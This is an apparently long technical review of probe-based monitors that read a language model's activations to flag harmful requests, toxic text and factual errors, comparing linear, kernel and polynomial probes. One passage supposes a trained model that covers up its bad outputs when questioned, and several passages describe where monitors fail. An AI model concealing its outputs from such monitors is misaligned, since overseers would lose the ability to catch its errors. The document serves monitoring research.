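The usual way to choose a layer is to fit a probe at each one and keep the probe that does best on validation data, which is labelled data kept out of training. This can select a probe that fails on other kinds of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", using a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

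Layer 4 would have scored about as high as layer 16 on a validation set without negations. The validation data should therefore include kinds of text that the training data lacks.

The right layer also depends on the task. In the same model, the truth of arithmetic statements became readable at a much later layer than the truth of simple facts. Some tasks also needed a different direction. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, and it had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82.

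Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o worked best, which is a reasonable place to start a search. The validation set must be large enough to tell layers apart. In one test, Zou and colleagues chose the layer and the sign with 25 examples, so a single example changed accuracy by four percentage points. Because the chosen layer's validation accuracy is partly due to luck, the builder needs a separate test set to measure its accuracy.

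### Appending a question

A last-token probe works only if the final activation contains the relevant information. Tillman and Mossing made this more likely by adding a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and an instruction to answer yes or no. They recorded the activation just before GPT-4o would have answered and trained a logistic probe on it. LAT's template works similarly, but Tillman and Mossing used labels to find the direction.

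They tested the idea on passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, on film reviews, and on GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions chosen because GPT-4o found them hard. For SimpleQA, they sampled five answers per question and kept only questions where all five were correct or all five were incorrect. Adding the question improved the probes, especially with few training examples. It also improved them, or at least didn't make them worse, when they were trained on English passages and tested on other languages, or trained on one format and tested on another.

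In the SimpleQA data, all five answers to each remaining question had the same label, so a probe could succeed by detecting which questions GPT-4o tends to get wrong, without assessing the particular answer. This shortcut is possible even though the training and test sets shared no questions.

Appending a question also reduces a probe's compute savings. Tillman and Mossing rewrote each conversation as plain text inside a new prompt, so the model had to process it a second time. When there are several categories to check, placing the question after the text saves compute, because the model can process the text once and then only the short question for each category. Putting a question before the text as well was slightly more accurate, but it requires the model to process the whole text again for every category.

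The training examples and the monitored responses need to include the same question. Poulis and colleagues found that, for simple facts, the directions fitted with and without a question were almost perpendicular, so a probe trained without a question may fail when one is added. Including the question also made some directions more general. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without a question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

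The activations after an appended question also differ from those that produced the response, which matters for detecting lies. Tillman and Mossing raise the possibility that training could produce a model that covers up its bad outputs when asked about them. The monitoring question might then trigger the cover-up. A probe that reads only the original activations adds no question that could trigger it.

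### Labelled directions and sparse autoencoders

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that is trained, without concept labels, to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions in a large learned collection. These directions are called features. A language model then writes a description of each feature, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge", from texts where the feature is active. In principle, someone who wants a monitor could look up a suitable feature without collecting any examples.

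*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this against directions fitted to labelled data. It took 500 concepts from the descriptions of existing features for two of Google's models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and used two layers of each model. Every concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, and about 72 test examples. The test set included difficult negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The AUROCs below are averages over all concepts and the four layers.

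| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Labelled activations | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | Labelled activations | 0.940 |
| Language model rating the text | A prompt | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | Labels to pick the feature | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Labelled text, no activations | 0.914 |
| LAT | Unlabelled activations | 0.712 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by description | The feature's description | 0.695 |

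The difference between the top two methods was not statistically significant. Using the labels to pick the best feature raised the autoencoder's score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of its low initial score therefore comes from descriptions that don't match what the features detect.

The score for word counts is a reason to be cautious about the highest scores in the table. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and the Gemma models wrote those without it, so differences in style may have made some examples easier to classify. Many of the concepts are also tied to particular words, which makes them easier to detect than falsehood.

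Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative test examples per concept, so that only about 1% of the test examples contained the concept. Depending on the layer, the F1 of difference in means dropped from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79, and the F1 of LAT dropped from 0.70–0.83 to 0.07–0.34. They chose each threshold to maximize F1, so a monitor with a threshold set in advance would probably do worse.

Sparse autoencoders seem to work better when a probe combines many features. Tillman and Mossing trained a logistic probe on the 1,000 most informative features, using each feature's highest value across a text. With enough examples, this worked about as well as appending a question and better than an ordinary last-token probe. But it sometimes generalized worse to new kinds of text, and training the autoencoder took 136 billion tokens. For a builder with a few hundred labelled examples and no trained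 autoencoder, difference in means and logistic regression are better starting points.

### Do good detectors also steer well?

Earlier work on truthfulness suggested that directions that detect a concept accurately also steer it well. In 2024 von Rütte and colleagues tested whether this held for other concepts. They fitted directions for truthfulness, appropriateness, humour, creativity and quality in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, each with and without chat training. They used logistic regression, difference in means and a version of LAT, with 512 examples per concept, a quarter of them reserved for testing.

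They then added each direction to the activations at a range of strengths while the models answered 64 prompts. They measured success by dividing the change in how often the concept appeared in the answers by the increase in perplexity, which indicates how much worse the altered model had become at predicting ordinary, well-written text. Better detection was clearly associated with better steering for truthfulness, but the relationship was weak or absent for the other concepts.

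For appropriateness, the probes could detect whether a reply suited the request, but adding the direction did not make the models better at telling toxic requests from harmless ones. It made them more likely to comply with both kinds, or more likely to refuse both. The LAT direction had the largest effect on Mistral, where it could move the share of compliant answers from 0% to 98%, even though LAT was the worst detector.

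Directions that classify statements about equally well can differ greatly in how well they steer a model. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to Llama 2's activations so that the model would label false statements as true. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for labeling false statements as true as confidently as the model labels true ones. On the 13B model, using directions fitted to the city statements, logistic regression scored 0.13 and difference in means 0.77. The two methods had very similar accuracy at classifying the same test statements. On the 70B model their steering scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

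Wu and colleagues found the same pattern across their 500 concepts. On a steering scale from 0 to 2, the logistic probe scored 0.098 and difference in means scored 0.239, while prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. Difference in means is therefore the better choice for a single vector used for both monitoring and steering, but these results are no reason to avoid logistic regression for monitoring alone.

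## Fitting a curved boundary and combining layers

A weighted sum of an activation's numbers can't separate the classes when bad responses lie on both sides of the acceptable ones. Suppose the first number, x, tracks tone, with icy put-downs at −2, ordinary replies at 0 and shouted insults at 2. The second number, y, is unrelated to abuse and has the same average in every group. Together, the put-downs and insults average 0 on x, the same as the ordinary replies. Difference in means therefore gives a direction of zero length, and every text gets the same score. Logistic regression also fails, because any cut-off on x that separates the insults from the ordinary replies misses the put-downs.

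The function x² − 2 separates the groups perfectly. It equals 2 for both kinds of abuse and −2 for ordinary replies, so a monitor can flag every text with a positive value.

Whether a real concept needs a curved boundary depends partly on the layer. If a layer encoded only whether the request was toxic and whether the reply was a refusal, each along its own direction, a flat boundary could correctly sort at most three of the four groups of replies that von Rütte and colleagues built, or 75% of the replies. Logistic regression, which fits a flat boundary, did clearly better than that on Llama 2's later layers, so the model must already have combined the two facts by then. Because a language model's own layers compute curved functions, a curved probe often adds little.

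### Finding the axis that matters

A builder who doesn't know that x is the relevant number can find it from slopes. The gradient of a classifier f at a given activation is a list of slopes, one per input number, and each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) multiplies each training example's gradient by itself, which gives a square grid of products, and averages the grids:

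M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient of x² − 2 is (2x, 0), so with one training text at each of the three positions, the gradients are (−4, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 0). Their average is zero because the opposite slopes cancel, just as the means did. Squaring the slopes removes their signs, so the entry of M for x is (16 + 0 + 16)/3 = 32/3. Every other entry is 0, so M identifies the x axis, which difference in means missed.

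Projecting the three groups onto the axis leaves them at −2, 0 and 2, so a linear rule still fails. The classifier that makes the final decision must therefore also be curved.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

The builder doesn't know a function like x² − 2 in advance, so the RFM learns one from labelled activations. It then computes that function's AGOP and uses the AGOP to learn a better function. Beaglehole and colleagues, three of whom had published the algorithm in 2024, run the RFM separately at each layer on the last token's activation.

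The algorithm starts from a measure of similarity called the Laplace kernel:

K(a, z) = exp(−√((a − z)ᵀ M (a − z)) / h)

M starts as the identity matrix, so the square root is the Euclidean distance between the activations a and z. Identical activations have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth h controls how quickly it falls.

The next step, kernel ridge regression, gives every training example a weight αᵢ and scores a new activation by its weighted similarity to all of them:

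f(z) = Σ αᵢ K(z, aᵢ), where α = (K + μI)⁻¹ y

In the second formula, K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, y is the list of labels, and μ is a penalty that plays the same role as λ in ordinary ridge regression. With h = 2, no penalty, and three training texts that differ only in x, the weights for the texts at −2, 0 and 2 are 1.16, −0.85 and 1.16. A new text at 1.5 scores 0.70 and one at 0.5 scores 0.21, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the first.

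The algorithm then computes the AGOP of f and puts it into the kernel in place of the old M. Differences between texts now count more along directions that affected the score and less along the others. With the M from the example, two texts that differ only in y have a similarity of 1, so the next fit can't be influenced by accidental patterns in y. Beaglehole's team repeated this cycle eight times at each layer for most datasets.

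After the last cycle, RFM takes the top eigenvectors of M as the concept vectors. For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of f along v. The top eigenvector maximizes this average, and each later eigenvector maximizes it among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. RFM can therefore represent a concept that depends on several directions, while difference in means always gives a single direction.

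Unlike a linear probe, a kernel classifier gives a score close to 0, the label for "acceptable", to any activation far from all the training examples, because its similarity to each of them is close to 0. In the example above, a text at 10 scores only 0.02, although it lies far beyond the insults. A monitor that uses this classifier could therefore accept abuse more extreme than anything in its training set, so the test set should include such abuse.

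### Combining layers

A single-layer probe ignores whatever the other layers encode, and the builder has to choose the layer. Beaglehole and colleagues use every layer instead. They fit a probe at each one, extract m concept vectors c from it, and project that layer's activation onto each vector. They then concatenate the results from all L layers into one list:

b = (c₁,₁ · a₁, …, c₁,ₘ · a₁, …, c_L,₁ · a_L, …, c_L,ₘ · a_L)

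A final classifier, called the aggregator, predicts the label from b. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last token alone has 131,072 numbers across the model's 32 layers, with 4,096 in each. For HaluEval, the team used two concept vectors per layer, so b has only 64 numbers.

The aggregator needs labelled examples that were not used to train the layer probes. Because the probes are fitted to their training examples, their projections separate those examples better than new text. An aggregator trained on the same examples would therefore give the projections too much weight, so the published algorithm trains it on the validation set.

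The layer probes and the aggregator can each be linear or RFM. Pairing RFM probes with a linear aggregator gives a flat boundary, even though RFM can fit a curved one, because the aggregator takes a weighted sum of projections that are themselves weighted sums of the activations. RFM then only chooses the directions, and the combination would fail on the tone example.

### What curvature and aggregation add

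Beaglehole and colleagues compared these versions on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B. The F1 scores below are for the 8B model and come from the February 2025 preprint, not the *Science* version. "HaluEval general" is the set of ordinary ChatGPT responses. LLM-Check is an earlier detector based on statistics of a model's activations. In the first five rows, the first method is the layer probe and the second is the aggregator.

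| Method | HaluEval | HaluEval general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, RFM | 0.939 | 0.720 | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| RFM, linear | 0.938 | 0.721 | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.645 | 0.890 |
| Linear, RFM | 0.930 | 0.713 | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.747 | 0.729 | 0.866 |
| Linear, linear | 0.931 | 0.711 | 0.620 | 0.619 | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.884 |
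| Logistic, logistic | 0.934 | 0.638 | 0.355 | 0.650 | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.874 |
| RFM, best layer | 0.917 | 0.669 | 0.614 | 0.674 | 0.814 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| Linear, best layer | 0.922 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.651 | 0.783 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Logistic, best layer | 0.927 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.658 | 0.564 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| LAT | 0.808 | 0.629 | 0.320 | – | 0.667 | 0.160 | 0.850 |
| LLM-Check | 0.105 | 0.025 | 0.608 | – | – | – | – |

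On HaluEval's question-answering examples, RFM throughout scored 0.939, linear regression throughout 0.931 and LAT 0.808. The gap between the first two, about one more correct classification per 110 examples, is probably real because the error on each score is 0.001–0.002. Logistic regression throughout, which has a flat boundary, scored 0.934. On Gemma it scored 0.922, against 0.920 for RFM and 0.896 for linear regression, so RFM's lead over linear regression on that model is no evidence that the boundary needs to be curved.

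Combining layers made more difference. On the general responses, it raised linear regression from 0.617 to 0.711 and RFM from 0.669 to 0.720. Some of this improvement may come from labels on the general responses rather than from the additional layers, because half of those responses were the aggregator's validation set. The result is therefore not a clean test of transfer to a new source, even though the directions came from the question-answering examples.

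A curved aggregator helped most clearly on ToxicChat. With linear probes on the 8B model, switching from a linear aggregator to RFM raised F1 from 0.687 (error 0.012) to 0.729 (error 0.016). It had no such advantage on the other models. On the 70B model, the all-linear version scored highest at 0.754, but its leads over RFM throughout (0.751) and linear probes with an RFM aggregator (0.749) were within error. The all-linear version was again nominally best on Gemma.

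On TruthGen, neither curvature nor aggregation clearly helped. A linear probe at one layer of the 8B model scored 0.887 and the best combination scored 0.890, each with an error of 0.005.

The FAVA results are too noisy to rank the leading methods. Using RFM throughout gave an F1 of 0.652 and using linear regression throughout gave 0.620, but each test set had only 100 texts and the errors are about 0.05. Even the best score is not impressive, because flagging every text would give an F1 of up to 0.63. This limit follows from a baseline that caught none of the bad texts but was 54.3% accurate, which means that at most 45.7% of the texts count as bad.

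On HaluEval-Wild, where the task is to sort requests into six types, a single layer worked better than combining layers. With aggregation, the final classifier had 192 inputs but only 250 examples to learn from, which may explain why aggregation didn't help. The errors are again 0.05 or more. Two pairs of rows for this dataset also match exactly in F1, accuracy and both error figures, which suggests a copying mistake in the preprint.

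For AgentHarm, the team used the one supplied validation set for both training and validation. An RFM aggregator on RFM probes scored 0.689, below the 0.815 of a linear aggregator on the same kind of probe. The more flexible RFM aggregator may have relied too heavily on projections already fitted to its training examples, but with only one split and no error estimate, the difference could also be due to chance.

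Beaglehole and colleagues emphasize that RFM was part of the best activation-based method on all of the hallucination tests with Llama 8B. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four of the eight combinations of RFM, linear and logistic regression include RFM. RFM probes with a linear aggregator, which have a flat boundary, were best or tied for best on four of the seven tests in the table, so RFM may have helped on these datasets mainly by choosing better directions.

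The comparison also puts logistic regression at a disadvantage, because the team left it at its software's default settings but tried 30 combinations of bandwidth and penalty for RFM and 11 penalties for linear regression. The preprint gives F1 and accuracy but no AUROC, so a score like 0.244 could reflect a badly placed threshold rather than a poor ranking. Someone building a monitor should probably try a well-tuned linear probe on several layers before a curved boundary.

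### Polynomial probes

A curved probe can also extend a linear one. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, did this with polynomials, so that a monitor could spend more computation on hard cases:

score = w₀ + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖ,ᵣ (uₖ,ᵣ · z)ᵏ, for k = 2, …, n

Here z is one layer's activation averaged over all tokens of a prompt. The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. The terms with k = 2 square the projections of z onto learned directions u, those with k = 3 cube them, and so on up to the fifth power. The function x² − 2 has this form, with w₀ = −2, no linear part, and one squared term whose direction is the x-axis.

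The learned directions keep the probe small. An activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so giving each pair of numbers its own weight would take about 29 million weights, and each triple about 155 billion. Each power instead uses 64 directions, which add 344,128 weights. The full probe has 1,381,889 weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues train the classifier one power at a time. They first fit the linear probe with logistic regression and freeze it. They then train the squared terms to improve the total score, freeze those, and repeat this for each higher power. A monitor can therefore stop after any power and still have a working classifier. When they trained all the terms together instead, versions cut off at a lower power were unreliable.

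Stopping early lets the probe adapt to each prompt. After each power, the monitor turns the score so far into a probability and stops if that probability lies outside the range from τ to 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, the monitor flags a prompt at 0.97 immediately but goes on to the squared terms for one at 0.60. For medium to high values of τ, early stopping often matched the full polynomial's F1 while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

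The method saves little computation compared with what the language model uses. Even the full probe has about 1.4 million weights and runs once per prompt, while Gemma has 27 billion and processes every token. The method would save more if a much larger judge handled the last uncertain cases. Oldfield's team suggests this extension but did not test it.

They also present the squared terms as a way to explain decisions, since the formula gives the exact contribution of each pair of activation numbers. A request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb was clearly flagged, with a score of 18.11 up to the squared terms. The largest contributions from single pairs were about 0.005. With over 14 million pairs, the explanation is barely readable, and the authors concede that the combinations lack obvious meaning to humans.

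### Results on WildGuard

Oldfield and colleagues tested the probes on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Many of the prompts are worded to get past a model's safeguards. As in ToxicChat, the labels describe the request, so the probes detect harmful requests. Oldfield and colleagues leave harmful responses to future work.

They used four open models to compare the polynomial probe with a linear probe and three other curved probes. A bilinear probe uses only products of pairs of numbers. An MLP is a small neural network, and an early-exit MLP is a deeper one that can answer after each of its layers. The table shows F1 on the test set as a percentage, averaged over five training runs, using whichever of two model layers did better on validation data.

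| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Early-exit MLP | 88.39 | 85.24 | 87.31 | 83.84 |
| Polynomial, fifth power | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat both neural networks on every model, but its lead over the linear probe ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and F1 is roughly as noisy. Averaging over training runs doesn't reduce this error, because every run used the same test prompts. The bilinear probe has a quarter as many weights as the polynomial and did slightly better on Llama.

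Much of the curved boundary's advantage over the linear one disappeared on the test set. For Qwen, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on validation data (held-out training prompts) but by only 0.04 on the test set. All the probes scored between 95 and 98.5 on validation data and between 83 and 89 on the test set, so scores differed far more between datasets than between probes.

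The choice of layer could matter as much as curvature. In a wider search on Llama 3.2 3B, the linear probe scored 84.62 at layer 12, higher than the polynomial's 84.48 at layer 16, the layer used in the main comparison. At layer 12 the polynomial scored 84.78, a lead of 0.16. Validation scores were also higher at layer 12, so someone using a linear probe could have chosen that layer without using the test set.

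The polynomial's gain over the linear probe was larger in some categories than on average. At layer 40 of Gemma, it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes and discrimination. Each category is only part of a small test set, so these figures are less certain than the overall score.

Better evidence for curvature comes from data the probes had not been trained on. Oldfield and colleagues took probes trained on WildGuardMix at the same Gemma layer and applied them to ToxicChat:

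| Probe | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.69% | 12.53% | 32.76% | 46.27% |
| Early-exit MLP | 82.79% | 10.07% | 38.95% | 52.97% |
| Polynomial | 82.24% | 7.99% | 44.40% | 57.66% |

The polynomial caught more toxic messages than the linear probe and raised fewer false alarms. Moving the linear probe's threshold to catch more toxic messages could not match this, because doing so never reduces false alarms. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the polynomial's lead was smaller, with an F1 of 69.02% against 66.27%, and both probes flagged nearly a third of the acceptable texts. On 200 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, the linear probe caught 99% and the polynomial caught all of them.

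Some of the false alarms come from different definitions of harmful content. ToxicChat labels "Show me some bikini wallpapers" as harmless, but the polynomial and the early-exit MLP both flagged it. A curved boundary can't fix a mismatch between the training labels and the policy the monitor is supposed to enforce.

Oldfield and colleagues also used WildGuardMix to compare the probes with prompted language models and two guard models, which are trained to detect unsafe text. The probes again read layer 40 of Gemma.

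| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Polynomial probe | 88.50% |
| MLP probe | 88.20% |
| Bilinear probe | 87.82% |
| Early-exit MLP probe | 87.76% |
| Linear probe | 86.86% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 86.63% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 83.24% |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.03% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.85% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 69.90% |

The linear probe and GPT-4o-mini are practically tied. The polynomial scores higher than every judge, but it was trained on about 69,000 prompts labelled under WildGuardMix's own definition of harm. The judges had only a general description of what to flag, including an instruction to be strict, and the authors say they did not tune it much. The judges are also small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't show how a probe would compare with a current frontier model or with a judge trained on the same examples.

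## Flagging factual errors

A probe receives only the model's activations and can't check claims against outside sources, so it can flag a false claim only if the activations differ from those for true claims. The difference might come from the model's uncertainty about what to write next, its weak representation of an unfamiliar name, or a pattern that false text tends to share. If a model has learned something false and represents it exactly as it represents facts, a probe can't detect the error.

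*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* sorts language models' factual errors by cause. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed 12,293 factual sentences built from Wikidata, a public database. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model writes the answer, and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by the name. One example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text. In the other type of error, the model has no information about the person and writes a plausible city, as in "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland".

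On Llama, existing detection methods distinguished the second type of error from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.86–0.93, compared with only about 0.48–0.69 for errors driven by the name. This gap supports the researchers' view that activations mainly reflect recall rather than truth.

This result follows partly from the sorting rule, which picks out errors that rely on the name as heavily as correct answers do. But the rule doesn't use the size of the activations at the subject's name. These activations were about the same size for correct answers and name-driven errors, and up to about 5% smaller for the other errors.

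Name-driven errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall, but about 29% for subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. For the least-viewed subjects, nearly all errors were of the detectable type. A monitor will therefore score better when tested on obscure subjects than on the subjects people ask about most.

### Labelling names, dates and citations

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single score for the whole response is of limited use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) introduces a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. The probe targets entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, because they have a clear beginning and end.

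The team started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many new requests on specialised topics, notable people, research citations and landmark American court cases. Every request included an instruction to give as many specific details as possible, which leads the model to make many errors.

Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then checked the responses using web search. It copied each entity word for word and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". An entity had to be correct in its context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counted as an error. The team discarded copied text that didn't appear in the response and treated both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinated.

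These labels are noisy. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The team also inserted 904 known errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of these errors and wrongly rejected 15.8% of the unaltered entities. True claims that are hard to find online probably get the "hallucinated" label too often, which would train the probe to flag obscure claims as well as false ones. Because the same procedure labelled the test data, even a perfect detector of false claims would not get a perfect score.

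### Training the token probe

Each token in a hallucinated entity gets the label 1, and every other token gets 0. The linear probe uses the same formula as logistic regression to compute the probability pᵢ that token i belongs to a hallucinated entity. It reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

An entity can be wrong because of a single token. In "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the final "02", yet all the tokens carry the label 1. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined a loss over tokens with a loss over whole entities, or spans:

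(1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ for i in s)

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, which is −log p for a hallucinated item and −log(1 − p) for any other. The first sum is over tokens and the second is over entities s. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for tokens outside, which are far more numerous.

Suppose the date is wrong and the probe gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token losses add up to 6.32, mostly because of the three harmless tokens. The span loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough to make it small. If the date were correct, the same scores would give a span loss of 2.30, so the probe has to give every token in a correct entity a low score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one in each entity. In testing,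 the entity's score is again its highest token score, here 0.9.

The team also trained versions with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. Adapters can reshape the activations to make errors easier to detect. They can also change the model's responses, which depend on the same activations, so the team added a penalty to limit these changes.

### Results on long answers

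Obeso and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained each probe on about 25,000 labelled responses from five models. They compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model assigns a low probability to the token it writes, and entropy is high when it spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Semantic entropy requires sampling ten alternative continuations, grouping them by meaning, and measuring how widely they spread across the groups.

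The table gives AUROC for the 70B model. HealthBench contains medical questions and MATH contains mathematics problems, and neither appeared in the training data. TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
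| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

The probes' advantage is large on long answers and less consistent elsewhere. On the 8B model, plain entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.938 against 0.918), and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on MATH. The TriviaQA scores overstate performance because the team followed Tillman and Mossing's method of keeping only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five.

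At a false-positive rate of 10% on LongFact, the 70B probe with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated entities, the linear probe 65%, and the best uncertainty measure 39%. In a response with 10 hallucinated and 40 supported entities, the best probe would catch about seven of the hallucinated ones and raise four false alarms. The test scored only the entities that Claude had marked. A deployed monitor would also score every other word, so it could raise more false alarms.

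The adapter results in the table come from a version with a weak penalty on changes to the next-token probabilities, which can give worse answers than the original model. On the 8B model, GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's in only 34.4% of comparisons. A stronger penalty raised this to 52.8% and lowered AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890. The linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, had an AUROC of 0.854.

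Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the model on SimpleQA. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped and gave an answer such as "I don't know". Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9% of all questions, and correct ones from about 21% to 10%. The team considers this loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

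### What the token probe detects

The result on MATH is surprising for a probe trained on names and dates. A mathematical solution has no marked entities, so the team used the highest token score in the whole response. Longer solutions have more tokens that could score high, and harder problems probably have longer solutions, so length may explain some of the result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the team applied the same rule to entropy and perplexity, and both did worse.

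Tests across models give a better idea of what the probes detect. The team trained a probe with adapters on each of five models and had it score text written by the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02–0.04 of its value on the model's own text. When Llama processes an answer by Gemma, its activations can't contain Gemma's uncertainty while writing, so the probe must be using something computable from the text. This could be how well a claim fits what the model processing it has learned, or how much the text resembles typical fabrications. Probes on larger models did better, which fits the first explanation, although they also had more adapter weights.

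A claim can be false even if every entity in it is real, as when a sentence says that a real academy elected a real scientist it never elected. Claude sometimes handled such cases by marking a whole phrase, but half of the marked spans were no longer than about five tokens. Obeso and colleagues describe errors about relationships between entities as a central limitation.

### A curved token probe

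In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (December 2025), Liang and Wang replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained it on the labelled long answers from Obeso's project, using a loss that gives extra weight to hard tokens and discourages high scores on many tokens at once. They also automated the search for the best layer.

| Dataset | AUROC, linear | AUROC, curved | Recall, linear | Recall, curved |
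|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| LongFact, extended | 0.889 | 0.940 | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17.3% | 68.9% |

Recall is again measured at a false-positive rate of 10%. The curved probe looks better on every measure except AUROC on HealthBench, but the figures may be unreliable. For every probe, the reported AUROC and accuracy match to four decimal places. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of the two columns is probably wrong. Perplexity also scored 0.30 on TriviaQA, far worse than chance, although it did well on that dataset in Obeso's tests.

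Liang and Wang also scored individual tokens rather than entities, so their 0.953 doesn't show an improvement on Obeso's results. Removing the part of the loss that emphasises hard tokens lowered AUROC by 0.37, far more than the difference between the linear and curved probes, so the choice of loss may matter more than a curved boundary.

### Warning before the answer

A token probe can flag a wrong date only once the model has started writing it. A monitor can warn earlier by reading the activation at the question's last token. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed* on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded this activation for each question and labelled it by whether the model then answered correctly. They subtracted the mean activation for incorrect answers from the mean for correct ones to get a direction,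 along which a higher score predicts a correct answer.

They trained the probe on TriviaQA and applied it to questions about which country a city is in, when notable people were born, and which country won an Olympic event. They compared it with the confidence the model stated when asked, and with classifiers that predicted the model's success from a separate numerical summary of the question's text. On TriviaQA, one of these text classifiers did slightly better than the probe. On the new subjects, the probe beat the best alternative by 5–18 AUROC points for cities, 10–22 for birth years and 4–15 for Olympic medals. So the activations contained information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the question's wording alone did not provide.

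About 160 questions were enough to find a direction that gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Some models sometimes replied "I don't know" without being told to, and these replies also tended to score low on the direction, which suggests that the direction tracks confidence.

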